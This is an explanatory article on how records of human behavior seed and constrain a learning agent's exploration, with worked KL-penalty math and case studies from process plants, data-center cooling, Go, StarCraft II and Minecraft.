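# Inherited blind spots when logged human behavior seeds an agent's exploration

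## How records of human behavior shape what an agent will try

A learning agent is a program that chooses actions, observes what follows and adjusts its later choices. Many agents that work in the physical world or on people's computers first learn from records of what people did, then continue learning through practice. In *Robot Self-Improvement via Human-Video Dynamics Models*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) first trained robots on videos of people. The robots then attempted seven real handling tasks, and a system that proposed corrections for their failed attempts raised their success rate from 40% to 81%.

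Records of human behavior save the agent time, but they also largely determine which actions it tries during practice, which it leaves alone and which it treats as safe. The agent can inherit a blind spot if the people in the records took a dangerous shortcut, never thought of a better method, or avoided a hazard so reliably that no recording shows it.

A kitchen robot with a burnt pan can scrub it, put it in the dishwasher, or leave it to soak. The robot's policy is the rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. Its reward is a number that scores the result, with a higher score for a cleaner pan. In reinforcement learning, a program changes the policy to collect more reward. This requires exploration, which means trying actions whose results the agent does not yet know, to learn from them. A robot that never soaks a pan cannot learn from its own experience that soaking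 works.

Logged data are records of situations, the actions taken in them and sometimes the outcomes. The behavior policy is the policy, usually a human's, that produced those actions. Behavior cloning trains a policy to predict the action taken in each recorded situation, and needs no rewards. Offline reinforcement learning uses rewards to train a reward-seeking policy from logged data alone. A policy learned by either method becomes a prior policy when developers use it to start, limit or guide later learning.

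### Why start from people at all

The alternative is to let the agent act at random until something works. García and Fernández (2014), in *Safe Exploration of State and Action Spaces in Reinforcement Learning*, explain that a random agent wastes much of its time in parts of the problem where a good policy would never go, and in a large problem it may never reach the parts that matter. It also has to enter a harmful situation before it can label it as harmful. In helicopter hovering, one of their test problems, a strategy that mixes in random actions can crash the machine repeatedly. Demonstrations from a competent teacher put the learner in the relevant region from the start.

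People's choices also reflect knowledge of hazards that nobody wrote down. In *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations*, Kim, Swamy and colleagues (2023) give the example of a household robot that must not break plates, whether it is making a sandwich or clearing the table. The owner is unlikely to mention this rule, and it is difficult to state mathematically, but a person who clears a table without breaking anything demonstrates it.

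Developers of office software reason similarly. Meta began logging its employees' keystrokes and clicks in 2026, saying its models "need real examples of how people actually use" computers (Toohey, 2026, *Meta backs off tracking workers' keystrokes after they revolt*). The company suspended the program after staff protested and the collected data leaked internally (Business Standard, 2026, *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired*).

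### Logged data as a starting policy

In a problem small enough to tabulate, behavior cloning works by counting. In *Posterior Behavioral Cloning*, Wagenmaker, Dong and colleagues (2025) define the cloned probability of an action in a situation as the number of times people took that action there, divided by the number of times the situation came up. Suppose 100 recordings show a burnt pan, and people scrubbed it 90 times, used the dishwasher 10 times and never soaked it. The clone then scrubs with probability 0.90, uses the dishwasher with probability 0.10 and never soaks. In a situation that never came up in the recordings, the clone picks an action at random.

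Wagenmaker and colleagues cite a 2020 result by Rajaraman and colleagues that a clone's expected shortfall against the person it imitates falls almost in inverse proportion to the number of recordings. The same result shows that no method without reward information can do much better in the worst case.

An agent that starts from an accurate clone of human behavior can still explore poorly. The clone gives low probability to actions that are rare in the logs and zero probability to actions that are absent, so an agent that practices by running the clone never samples the absent ones, however long it practices. Wagenmaker and colleagues prove that in some problems, with fewer than 1/(20ε) recordings, there is at least an even chance that no policy limited to the clone's actions comes within ε of the person's performance. For ε = 0.001, that threshold is only 50 recordings, so the theorem matters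 most for situations with few recordings, though a large data set can contain many of these.

Adding random noise, so that the agent occasionally ignores the clone and picks any action, gives every action a chance of being tried. But the agent will also act randomly in situations where the person's choice was clear and correct, so random actions must be rare if performance is not to suffer. In the worst case that Wagenmaker and colleagues construct, they must be so rare that the practice needed to see a given human action grows almost in proportion to the number of recordings.

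Their own fix adds the extra variety where there are few records. It starts by adding one to the count of every action, so the pan probabilities become 91/103, 11/103 and 1/103, and soaking rises from zero to about 0.01. The added one changes the probabilities a lot when there are only three recordings and hardly at all when there are thousands. They then mix the result with the plain clone.

The guarantee concerns actions that the person sometimes takes but that the sample missed. It was not meant to sort actions that people never take. Mixing bleach and vinegar in the pan, which gives off chlorine gas, would receive the same added count as soaking.

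### Logged data as a limit on allowed actions

Offline reinforcement learning also has trouble with actions missing from the logs. It estimates how much reward each action leads to and favors the action with the highest estimate. The estimate for an action that nobody took is a guess, so the method tends to pick actions whose reward it has overestimated. More data on the other actions may not help. *Fast Rates for Offline Contextual Bandits with Forward-KL Regularization under Single-Policy Concentrability* (2026) states formally that when the reference policy leaves some actions out, offline data cannot in general identify the best unrestricted policy, unless one assumes that the results of one action reveal something about another.

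Developers respond in two main ways. Some confine the agent to the support of the data, the actions that appear in the logs often enough in a given situation to learn from. Others apply pessimism, scoring actions low when the logs contain little data about them. Both approaches assume that value estimates for rare actions are unreliable, and then treat those actions as if they were bad. This is often sensible for a first deployment.

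In *Escaping Offline Pessimism*, Roknilamouki, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) argue that pessimism keeps a newly deployed agent away from untested and possibly harmful actions, but also blocks the exploration that would reveal which of them were harmless. Dropping the pessimism brings the original danger back. The researchers propose rewarding the agent for moving along the edge of familiar territory, where uncertainty is moderate and recovery is still likely. In a two-dimensional navigation task, the agent did this while still heading for its goal. However, they specified the uncertainty map themselves in that test, and estimating such a map from real logs is a large part of the difficulty.

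### Logged data as a KL penalty

A softer approach lets the agent move away from the prior policy but penalizes it according to how far it moves, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. Developers of language models use this KL penalty to keep a model close to human text during reinforcement learning.

Take a single situation. Write p(a) for the prior probability of action a, q(a) for its probability under a new policy, and r(a) for its reward. The divergence is

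KL(q‖p) = Σ q(a) log [ q(a) / p(a) ],

where the sum runs over the actions. It is zero when the two policies are identical and positive otherwise. A number β sets the price, and the agent looks for the policy q that maximizes

Σ q(a) r(a) − β KL(q‖p).

Under this rule rarity means expense. Committing fully to one action costs β log [1/p(a)], which grows as the prior probability falls.

The best policy has an exact formula. The shortest derivation rewrites the whole objective as a single divergence, as *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) does. Put both terms under one sum:

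Σ q(a) { r(a) − β log [ q(a) / p(a) ] }.

Because r(a) equals β log exp(r(a)/β), the reward can move inside the logarithm:

−β Σ q(a) log { q(a) / [ p(a) exp(r(a)/β) ] }.

The quantities p(a) exp(r(a)/β) do not add up to 1, so they are not yet probabilities. Call their total Z, and let t(a) = p(a) exp(r(a)/β) / Z. The objective is now

β log Z − β KL(q‖t).

The first term does not depend on q. The second is at most zero, and it equals zero only when q equals t. The best policy is therefore t, and each new probability is proportional to the prior probability times exp(reward/β).

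*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the same formula using the textbook method of Lagrange multipliers. Dymetman (2026), in *Exponential families from a single KL identity*, finds the formula in control theory work from 2005 and 2007, and remarks that researchers who fine-tune language models largely rediscovered it.

For the burnt pan, let scrubbing earn a reward of 0, the dishwasher 1 and soaking 3, with β = 0.5.

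| Action | Prior probability | Reward | exp(reward/β) | Prior × exp(reward/β) | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scrub | 0.90 | 0 | 1 | 0.90 | about 0.55 |
| Dishwasher | 0.10 | 1 | 7.39 | 0.74 | about 0.45 |
| Soak | 0 | 3 | 403.43 | 0 | 0 |

The agent moves a long way toward the dishwasher but never soaks the pan, although soaking earns three times as much. It does not move all the way to the dishwasher, because that would earn 1 but incur a penalty of 0.5 × log 10, about 1.15, which is worse than staying put. A lower β moves the agent closer to always using the dishwasher, which it does more than 99.9% of the time at β = 0.1, but never makes it soak the pan. No finite reward for soaking would help, because the formula multiplies it by zero. *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (2026) proves that in the extreme case, where the prior gives no probability to any successful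 answer, the best policy under the penalty is the prior itself.

A small prior probability makes a large difference. With the add-one counts from the previous calculation, the probability of soaking rises from about 0.01 to about 0.70.

Very small probabilities are nearly as bad as exact zeros, which neural networks seldom output. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (2025) shows that the best policy keeps the same support as the prior, and that the ratio between new and old probabilities stays within fixed bounds. With rewards from 0 to 3 and β = 0.5, no action can become more than about 403 times as likely as before. An action that starts with a probability of one in a million can reach at most about four in ten thousand, and the agent must first try it by chance to learn that it is rewarded.

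The hard limit also depends on the order of the two policies in the penalty. With the order reversed, as KL(p‖q), *Fast Rates for Offline Contextual Bandits with Forward-KL Regularization under Single-Policy Concentrability* finds only a finite penalty for actions outside the prior's support. The agent may then try those actions, but if it has only logged data, it still has no basis for knowing how they will turn out.

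### Logged data as an estimate of danger

Developers can also use the logs to judge which situations are dangerous. García and Fernández store recorded situations and measure how far a new one lies from the nearest of them. They assign a risk of 0 within a set distance and 1 beyond it, explicitly assuming that damage never occurs in a familiar situation. Their demonstrations came from automatic controllers, which they assumed would behave safely. The assumption that familiar situations are safe is harder to justify with human records. If every cook in the recordings leaves the pan's handle sticking out over the edge of the stove, the rule gives that scene a risk of 0.

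A second family of methods tries to recover the rules that people were following. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes the usual loop, which trains a policy under a guessed set of constraints, compares it with the expert's behavior, revises the constraints, and repeats until the two match. *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019) selects the constraints that make the demonstrations most probable. Kim and colleagues look for behavior that would have earned a high reward but that the expert passed up, and they forbid it on the presumption that the expert had a reason.

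This treats an action's absence as evidence that it is dangerous, and the more reward the action would have earned, the stronger that evidence becomes. Soaking the pan is therefore likely to be forbidden. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that constraints learned from a single task tend to forbid everything the expert did not do, instead of only what was unsafe. They counter this with demonstrations of several tasks that share the same safety rules, since experts with different goals collectively visit more situations. Even so, if two possible constraints differ only in situations that no expert visited, the demonstrations cannot be used to tell which is correct.

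Depending on the method, an action that never appears in the logs can be improbable, have an unreliable value estimate, be penalized, or be forbidden. Its absence alone doesn't show whether people never thought of it or knew to avoid it.

### Four kinds of blind spot

The faults that an agent can pick up from logged data fall into four kinds.

- An unsafe habit is a hazardous action that is common in the logs, so that the agent takes it to be normal. The handle over the edge of the stove is one.
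- A missing option is a good action that is rare or absent in the logs, so that the agent never tries it. Nobody soaked the pan.
- An unseen danger is a hazard that people avoided so well that the logs never show it. No recording contains bleach mixed with vinegar, so none contains the gas.
- A misread outcome arises when a confounder makes an action look better or worse than it is. If people save the dishwasher for the worst pans, and the logs do not record how burnt each pan was, the dishwasher will look like a poor way to clean them.

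A confounder is something that influenced both the recorded action and its outcome, here the state of the pan. If the logs leave it out, it can distort both what an agent learns and how the agent is tested. Off-policy evaluation uses data from one policy to estimate how well a new policy would do. If it uses the same logs the agent learned from, its estimate can repeat the new policy's error.

An agent that learned from people can also fail for reasons unrelated to the records of their behavior. A robot rewarded only for speed will break plates even if the people it learned from were careful. A useful check is whether the fault would go away with different records but the same reward, learning method and evaluation.

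### The earlier meaning of "blind spot"

In reinforcement learning, the term "blind spot" goes back to *Discovering Blind Spots in Reinforcement Learning* (Ramakrishnan, Kamar and colleagues, 2018), where it has a different meaning. There, a blind spot is a region where an agent trained in a simulator makes unexpected errors because the simulator does not match the real world. The paper's example is a car trained in a simulation without ambulances. When it meets an ambulance on a real road, it drives on confidently because the street looks the same to it with or without one. Formally, a situation in the simulator is a blind spot if the agent's chosen action is unacceptable in at least one real situation that the agent cannot tell apart from it.

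On that definition, the simulator causes the fault and human feedback helps to find it, whereas in the four kinds above the human records cause it. A later paper, *A Bayesian Approach to Identifying Representational Errors* (2021), uses the term differently, for features that an actor cannot perceive. Its method infers these features from the actor's behavior, such as a simulated color-blind agent's inability to tell red from green.

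In 2018, Ramakrishnan and colleagues made an early measurement of a danger that an agent cannot see. They modified a video game in which a paddle catches falling fruit, adding bad fruit that the agent could not tell from good. They then trained a model to predict where the agent would go wrong, using several kinds of feedback from an expert, which was another trained program rather than a person. They scored the predictions by F1, which combines missed errors and false alarms and equals 1 when there are neither.

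When the expert objected only to seriously bad actions, feedback at randomly chosen moments scored 0.825 on situations the feedback had covered. Corrections, in which the expert watched the agent play and stepped in, scored 0.636. Demonstrations scored 0.209, or 0.084 when the expert also reviewed each point where the agent would have acted differently. A skilled player moves away from bad fruit early, so its demonstrations show almost nothing about what happens near it. With a strict expert, who objected to anything short of the best action, demonstrations and corrections both scored about 0.48.

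In a second game, where a bird flies between pipes, the agent could use the model to decide when to ask for help. With the lenient expert, an agent that never asked scored about −316, and one that relied on corrections scored −125. The agent that relied on reviewed demonstrations scored −373, worse than never asking. The expert had shown it how to fly low into the dangerous pipes, and the opening moments of those flights had been marked as safe in the review, so the agent did not ask for help at those moments and flew high.

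## Process plants: what operators' records leave out

Chemical engineers were analyzing plant records by computer decades before anyone trained a learning agent on them. They fitted regressions, hoping to learn which settings gave the best yield. A regression fits a line relating an outcome to an input, and people tend to read its slope as how much raising the input by one unit will change the outcome. In "Use and Abuse of Regression" (1966), the statistician George Box explained why a slope taken from ordinary plant records may not predict what happens when someone changes the setting.

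Box's example is a reactor whose raw material sometimes contains an impurity that nobody measures. The impurity lowers the yield and makes the contents froth, which operators treat by raising the pressure. Pressure has no effect on yield, but the records show low yields whenever it was high.

Suppose each unit of impurity lowers yield by 2 points and leads the operators to add 1 bar of pressure. The regression then shows a loss of 2 points per bar, and it predicts yield quite well while the operators keep to their routine. But if a manager holds the pressure down to improve yield, the yield will stay just as poor and the reactor will fill with froth. Collecting more of these records narrows the margin of error without correcting the slope.

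The impurity is a confounder that causes the outcome to be misread, much as a treatment can look harmful because doctors give it to the sickest patients. Box returned to the point thirty years later in *Quality Quandaries* (1996), warning that regression on "happenstance data" can be useful for prediction but "totally misleading" about causes. Mosteller and Tukey (1977) quoted his view that the only way to learn how a complex system responds to a disturbance is to disturb it. They called this "uncomfortably strong", but then accepted it as, if anything, too weak.

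The problem remains in reinforcement learning. *Confounding Robust Continuous Control via Automatic Reward Shaping* (2026) notes that logs from a competent policy that covers the actions well should be enough to train a near-optimal agent, if nothing important is hidden. When a key factor is hidden, even leading methods perform worse, and adding good-quality logs does not help.

### Inputs that hardly move

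Plant records have a second fault, which would remain even if the records included every impurity. Quality Digest points out that companies deliberately keep variation in their operations small. Operators hold a setting steady because it matters, which makes its effect hard to see in the records.

The standard error of a slope, which is the typical size of the error in its estimate, is approximately

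noise / (√n × spread of the input),

where n is the number of independent readings and the spread is the input's standard deviation. Let the noise be 1. With 10,000 logged points and a spread of 0.1, the standard error is 1/(100 × 0.1), or 0.1. With 100 deliberate trials and a spread of 2, it is 1/(10 × 2), or 0.05. The trials give half the error from a hundredth of the data, and the logs would need 40,000 points to match them.

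A true slope of 0.15 would be three standard errors from zero in the trials but only one and a half in the logs, where an analyst could easily dismiss it as noise. Real logs are usually less informative than this calculation suggests, because readings taken seconds apart are not independent.

### Why feedback hides a plant's response

Most plants run under feedback: a controller, or an operator watching a gauge, adjusts a valve in response to the latest reading. Let y be the temperature's distance from its target, u the valve setting and e a random disturbance. Suppose that a fraction a of the distance carries over from one minute to the next, that the valve adds b times its setting, and that the controller always chooses u = −ky. Then

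y(t+1) = a·y(t) + b·u(t) + e(t) = (a − bk)·y(t) + e(t).

The logs determine a − bk but not a and b separately, which is known as the closed-loop identification problem. With k = 0.8, a plant with a = 0.9 and b = 0.5 produces the same records as a plant with a = 0.5 and b = 0, where the valve does nothing, because a − bk is 0.5 for both. An engineer who had only the logs could not tell which plant produced them, however long the logs ran.

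The solution is to move the valve for some reason other than the reading. Engineers can add a small random signal to the valve setting, change the target, or switch between controllers with different values of k. Human operators' inconsistency also adds some variation, but they may be responding to something unrecorded.

These gaps in the records matter little if a model is only used to monitor the plant. In its slides, ProSensus, a process-modeling company, distinguishes passive uses such as monitoring, which need no causal model, from active uses such as control, which do. A model can be causal in a particular input only if that input varied independently in the data.

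### Evolutionary operation

Box had proposed a practical remedy nine years before his regression paper. In *Evolutionary Operation* (1957), he argued that a plant should produce both a product and information about how to improve it, and that its own staff could gather this information during normal production.

The staff choose two or three settings, such as temperature and pressure, and run the plant at combinations slightly above and below the usual values, one at a time. The changes are small enough that the product should still be fit to sell. Noise hides such small effects in a single round, so the staff repeat the rounds until the averages clearly differ. Then they move the usual settings toward the best combination and start again.

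In the frothing reactor, a schedule would now set the pressure. Some high-pressure runs would fall on clean batches and some low-pressure runs on impure ones, and the false slope would shrink toward zero. With such small steps, though, the pressure would still vary too little. A planned spread of 0.1 needs as many independent readings as an accidental one, so exploring safely in this way takes longer.

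An early rule for safe exploration is to take small steps from normal running, and later work in robotics also keeps trials near the edge of known data. The rule assumes that no serious hazard lies within one such step. It can also miss a much better setting if reaching that setting means passing through worse ones.

### Cooling a Google data center

*Data center cooling using model-predictive control* (Lazic, Lu and colleagues, 2018) describes a system for one of Google's large server floors, where dozens of units blow air over pipes of cold water. The system sets each unit's fan speed and water valve to keep the air in front of the servers close to a target temperature and pressure while using little power and water.

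Each unit on the floor already had a hand-tuned automatic controller, and the team had the controllers' logs. The logs recorded a machine's behavior rather than a person's, but they had the faults described above. The controllers kept the floor so steady that the logs varied too little to show what the fans and valves did. They also kept the air leaving each unit a fixed number of degrees warmer than the water entering it, so a model trained on the logs could learn that relationship without learning what the valve did.

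So the team collected its own data. It started with a model that predicted no change, and for about three hours let every fan and valve follow a random walk, moving each control by a random amount every 30 seconds. The team limited the size of each move, because abrupt changes can wear out the hardware, and kept each setting within a safe range chosen using the logs. If no logs are available, the researchers suggest starting with a cautious range and widening it gradually.

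The team fitted a linear model to these data to predict each sensor from the last two and a half minutes of nearby readings and settings. Every 30 seconds, a model-predictive controller searches for the lowest-cost sequence of settings within the limits, applies only the first step, and plans again from the new readings. It updates the model as it runs, but only with readings that the model predicted badly, so that hours of steady running do not outweigh the informative data.

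To test whether the exploration was worthwhile, the team trained the same kind of model on three data sets and let each model control the floor for about a day. The costs below are in the units of the program's objective and are based only on readings close to both targets.

| Training data | Share of readings close to target | Average cost |
|---|---|---|
| 3 hours of random exploration | 85.8% | 110.2 |
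| 1 week of logs from the old controllers | 77.2% | 117.9 |
| 3 hours under a controller that always took its best guess | 87.9% | 140.4 |

The week of logs held 56 times as much data as the exploration, but the model trained on it cost 7% more to run and was on target less often. Since the objective and the learning method were the same, the logs are the most likely cause. The margin is not large, however. Across all readings, the average costs were almost equal (115.9 and 116.6), though differences in conditions and accuracy make those figures hard to compare. When the team counted only on-target readings, the exploration model was cheapest at every combination of water temperature and server load they compared.

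The third model did worst, although its data covered a wider range of settings than the logs did. The agent had gathered that data itself without deliberately exploring, so replacing inherited records with an agent's own experience is not enough if the agent only does what already looks best.

The new system cut the cost of cooling the floor by 6% compared with the old controllers when it used the same air-temperature target, and by about 9% when it controlled the temperature at the servers directly. It cost more than the old controllers when the water was cool and the servers were lightly loaded. Each version of the new system ran for about a day, compared with a week for the old controllers, and the researchers say that measuring the savings precisely would take longer trials.

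### A model that ignored the controls

A later project shows the same fault more clearly. In *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*, Luo, Paduraru and colleagues (2022) worked on the cooling plants of a university campus and a mixed-use building. Their logs covered less than a year of operation under a fixed set of rules, which engineers had written from experience and physics. Many of the actions never changed. The neural network trained on these logs predicted energy use well, but often without using the actions at all.

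Prediction error could not reveal that the model was ignoring the actions, because ignoring them does not make predictions worse on data where they never change. The team found the problem by changing inputs, such as moving the chilled-water temperature setting by half a degree Fahrenheit, and comparing the model's predictions with what cooling engineers expected. They then split the network into separate parts with their own inputs, which brought its predictions closer to the engineers' expectations. They also favored data from the agent's own operation over the old logs, though the agent produced only about 300 records a day.

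In three-month trials, with the agent and the old rules generally running on alternate days, the agent cut energy use by 9% at one site and 13% at the other. Some of the gain came from an option missing from the operators' records. In certain conditions the agent made the cooling towers work harder than the rules did, which used more power there but saved more in the chillers. The agent had to stay within 59 limits on its actions and 24 on the plant's readings, and according to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) it handed control back to the old rules when it had no safe action. The trials were too short for the team to measure how much each repair contributed.

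### DeepThermal: learning from power station operators

Coal-fired power stations resemble Box's reactor more closely, because people still make many of the adjustments. In *DeepThermal*, Zhan, Xu and colleagues (2021) trained an agent on one to two years of operators' records from each plant, typically one to two million entries after processing. The agent recommends settings for 30 to 50 grouped controls, such as air valves. Its reward weights combustion efficiency at 0.8 and lower nitrogen oxide emissions at 0.2, and separately penalizes load, pressure or temperature that breaks a safety limit.

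The agent could not explore at random in a live boiler, so the team trained a neural network on the logs to simulate the boiler and let the agent explore in the simulation. They did this partly to get beyond the operators' "stereotyped control strategies". Two filters restrict what the agent can learn there. The first adds small random errors to the simulator's inputs and discards any simulated step where the predictions scatter too much. The second estimates how common each combination of situation and action is in the logs. It leaves the reward for common combinations unchanged and reduces it for rare ones, with larger reductions for rarer combinations. The method is pessimistic but leaves some room for untried actions that the simulator seems to predict reliably.

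Neither filter would catch Box's impurity. If operators always responded the same way to some unrecorded property of the coal, the logs would contain plenty of examples, and the simulator's predictions would be stable but wrong. The first filter could even favor the fault that Luo and colleagues found, since a simulator that ignores a control gives steady predictions when that control is disturbed. Zhan and colleagues judged their simulator by its prediction error, the same kind of measure that failed to reveal the problem in the cooling plants. They reduced the risk of hidden causes by including the coal's chemistry, which staff can enter by hand, but acknowledge that heat and pressure keep sensors out of parts of the boiler.

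The agent only recommends values. A screen shows each one beside the current value, and an operator makes any change. An experienced operator can refuse advice that looks dangerous, but this protects less well against advice that repeats an unsafe habit, because the habit would look normal to operators who share it.

The developers installed the system at four Chinese plants. They reported six tests at two of them, most lasting between one and one and a half hours. The peak gain in efficiency ranged from 0.31 to 0.65 percentage points across the tests, and the largest was from 93.34% to 93.99%. The researchers estimate that a half-point gain would save a 600-megawatt unit more than 4,000 tons of coal a year. But they measured each gain from the start of the test to the best value reached, without a matching period under the operators' usual strategy, so some of the rise could be ordinary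 drift.

### Operators' logs in 2025 and 2026

Operators are retiring, which gives recent projects a new reason to learn from them. *HOFLON* (2025) deals with plant start-ups and switches between product grades, which have long depended on a few experts. The method combines offline learning with optimization during the transition to avoid overrating actions missing from the logs. In two case studies, a polymerization reactor and a paper machine, its average reward was higher than that of the best transition in the historical data.

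*Safe Deployment of Offline Reinforcement Learning via Input Convex Action Correction* (2025) also argues for using historical data, because half-trained agents are too dangerous for a real chemical plant and simulators miss much of how a plant behaves. Other developers use the logs only as a starting point. *Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (2025) describes an industrial distillation column controller that first learned from historical operating data, which contained the stepwise adjustments typical of manual control, and then continued learning on the real column.

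The longest of these trials took place in a data center. Zhan, Zhu and colleagues (2025) ran 2,000 hours of experiments for *Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning* and reported energy savings of 14% to 21% in the cooling system with no safety violations. This is strong evidence that an agent can improve on the behavior in its logs without random exploration on the live system. Such evidence is still scarce. *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026) concludes that proof from deployment has not kept up with how sophisticated the algorithms have become.

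Operators can also limit what an agent can try after training. *The Challenges of Using Reinforcement Learning for Controlling Industrial Energy Systems* (2026) warns that operators may be less willing to accept an agent, even one that performs well, if it runs the plant very differently from the rules they know. An agent that has found an option missing from the operators' records will often depart sharply from those rules.

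## Games: agents trained with and without human play

Researchers can train one game-playing program on human games and another on none, then compare how well the two play. The comparison comes close to showing what an agent would have learned without human records. Engineers cannot rerun a plant's history without the operators' records to find this out. Games also have an unambiguous score, so when a program plays badly, the reward is less likely to be at fault.

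### AlphaGo and AlphaGo Zero

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid to surround territory and capture each other's stones. *AlphaGo* (Silver and Hassabis, 2016) describes how Google DeepMind built a program to play it. The team first used behavior cloning to train a neural network on 30 million moves from expert games, until it predicted the human move 57% of the time, compared with the previous record of 44%. The program then improved through self-play between its own networks. It beat the European champion 5–0 in October 2015, and the following March it defeated Lee Sedol, an 18-time world champion.

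The human games also guided AlphaGo's search. Before each move the program simulated many continuations, and the cloned network influenced which ones it looked at. Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, give a common form of the rule. At each step the simulation follows the move with the highest value of

Q(a) + c · p(a) · √N / (n(a) + 1),

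where Q(a) is the estimated result of move a, p(a) is its prior probability, N is the number of simulations that have passed through the position, n(a) is how many of them tried a, and c is a constant. The second term is a bonus for moves that the search has neglected. For an untried move it equals c · p(a) · √N. A move with a thousandth of the prior probability therefore needs a million times as many simulations to earn the same bonus, and a move with a prior of zero never earns one.

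AlphaGo started from human play but still found moves that people avoided. In its second game against Lee, it played Move 37, a "shoulder hit" on the fifth line from the edge. Players learn from childhood to use that move only on the third or fourth line. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) quotes an interview in which David Silver, AlphaGo's lead researcher, recalled that some players thought the operator had made a mistake. Besides learning from human play, AlphaGo could simulate the consequences of a rare move and learn from winning.

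A year later the team removed the human games. AlphaGo Zero began with random moves and learned only by playing itself. After three days it won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated Lee (Silver and Hassabis, 2017, *AlphaGo Zero*), and after 40 days it was stronger than every earlier version. *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook, points out that self-play creates its own curriculum, from easy examples to harder ones.

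AlphaGo Zero's 100–0 win over AlphaGo shows that a program can reach the top level of Go without human games, but the score does not measure how much those games had held AlphaGo back, because the team changed other things too. AlphaGo Zero used one network instead of two, took only the stones on the board as input, and no longer played out fast random games to judge a position. Silver and Hassabis write that all of these changes helped, but they give most of the credit to the new training algorithm.

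Imitation remains the better way to predict what people will do. Jacob and colleagues trained a network on about 73,000 professional games, and it predicted 57.8% of the moves in later games. Self-taught programs are far stronger, but they often play in ways that people find hard to understand. Pure clones have not got past the middle expert ranks on online servers, even when trained on top players' games. When Jacob and colleagues added a short search to their clone, its accuracy rose to 58.5% and it played better, so part of the clones' weakness comes from copying moves without looking ahead.

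### Openings that people had missed

Go players study joseki, standard sequences of corner moves that people have refined over thousands of years. In the interview that Dharna and colleagues quote, Silver said that AlphaGo Zero rediscovered all the human joseki during its 40 days of training. It later dropped some of them for sequences that nobody knew, which top players have since adopted.

This is good evidence that a very large body of skilled play was missing some options. It also suggests that the human records were mostly sound, since an agent that had never seen them first arrived at the same sequences. The differences extend beyond the corners. *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go* (2026) finds that strong programs play slightly closer to the edge than people do, move more often to a distant part of the board, and avoid early contact with enemy stones.

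Some departures from human play are choices between moves that are about equally good. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021) examines how AlphaZero, a self-taught chess program, replies to the Ruy Lopez, a common opening. Across four training runs with different random starts, it settled on either the Berlin defense or a more traditional pawn move, which are close to equal in theory. Human players took a long time to appreciate the Berlin, so an agent that cloned older human games would seldom have tried it. AlphaZero could come to favor it soon after learning the basics.

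### StarCraft II: where self-play alone stalls

StarCraft II is a video game in which players gather resources, build armies and fight in real time. An agent has about 10²⁶ possible actions at each step, and a game lasts thousands of steps. In *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues explain why it is hard to learn the game by trial and error. Suppose an agent has learned to fight well with ground units. Building aircraft and using them well takes a long, precise series of actions, and a clumsy attempt loses more games than continuing with ground units. The reward therefore steers the agent away from aircraft before it can learn to use them well.

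AlphaStar used human records in three ways. It began as a clone of human players, trained on 971,000 recorded games by players in the top 22% of the rankings. During reinforcement learning, a KL penalty kept it close to that clone. It sometimes also earned extra reward for following a strategy sampled from a human game. The team added these one at a time and measured each version's Elo rating, a scale of playing strength on which a bot that never acts scored 0.

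| Use of human records | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| None | 149 |
| Cloning only, without reinforcement learning | 936 |
| Reinforcement learning that starts from the clone | 1020 |
| The same, with a KL penalty | 1400 |
| The same, with rewards for human strategies | 1540 |

The agent without human records was weaker than the game's built-in "Very Easy" bot, which had an Elo rating of 418. Reinforcement learning starting from the clone added only 84 points, which corresponds to winning about 62% of games against the clone. The KL penalty added another 380, equivalent to winning about 90% of games against the version without it.

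In the burnt-pan example, the same kind of penalty kept the agent from ever finding the best action, but in StarCraft it kept the agent from abandoning good human strategies before it had learned to carry them out. These tests used one map, one match-up and limited training, so an agent without human records might do better with more training. In the full system, the clone ranked above 84% of human players and the final AlphaStar above 99.8%.

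### Minecraft: from online videos to diamonds

In Minecraft, players dig up materials and craft them into tools that let them reach better materials. In *Video PreTraining (VPT)*, Baker, Akkaya and colleagues (2022) set an agent the goal of making a diamond pickaxe within ten minutes, using an ordinary mouse and keyboard. The first step is usually to collect a log, which takes about 60 consecutive presses of the attack button. An agent that pressed the button at random half the time would succeed about once in a billion billion tries.

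The internet has plenty of Minecraft videos, but they do not record which keys the player pressed. OpenAI paid people to play while software logged their keys and mouse, and trained a model on 1,962 hours of these recordings to work out each action from the frames before and after it. The model identified 90.6% of key presses correctly. OpenAI used it to label about 70,000 hours of online video, then trained a second model to imitate the play in that video. The second model could chop trees, but in an hour of play it made 0.19 crafting tables on average, compared with 5.44 for the paid players.

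The team then applied reinforcement learning, with a reward for each item on the way to the pickaxe. An agent that started from random behavior earned almost no reward and never learned to collect logs reliably. An agent that started from the clone learned to mine iron ore and build a furnace, but not to smelt the ore.

The videos did show people smelting, but Baker and colleagues think the clone gave it too low a probability for the agent to find it by chance. They first trained the clone further on videos of players starting a new world, then repeated the reinforcement learning. Those videos were already part of the 70,000 hours, so giving more weight to the relevant part of the existing records was enough for the agent to discover smelting.

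The resulting agent compared well with people whom the researchers gave the same goal:

| Item obtained within ten minutes | Agent | People |
|---|---|---|
| Iron pickaxe | over 80% | 57% |
| Diamond | almost 20% | 15% |
| Diamond pickaxe | 2.5% | 12% |

A KL penalty for diverging from the clone was again essential. Without it, the agent got no further than logs, planks, sticks and crafting tables, probably because while it practiced chopping wood, it forgot later skills, such as making a pickaxe, that had not yet earned it any reward.

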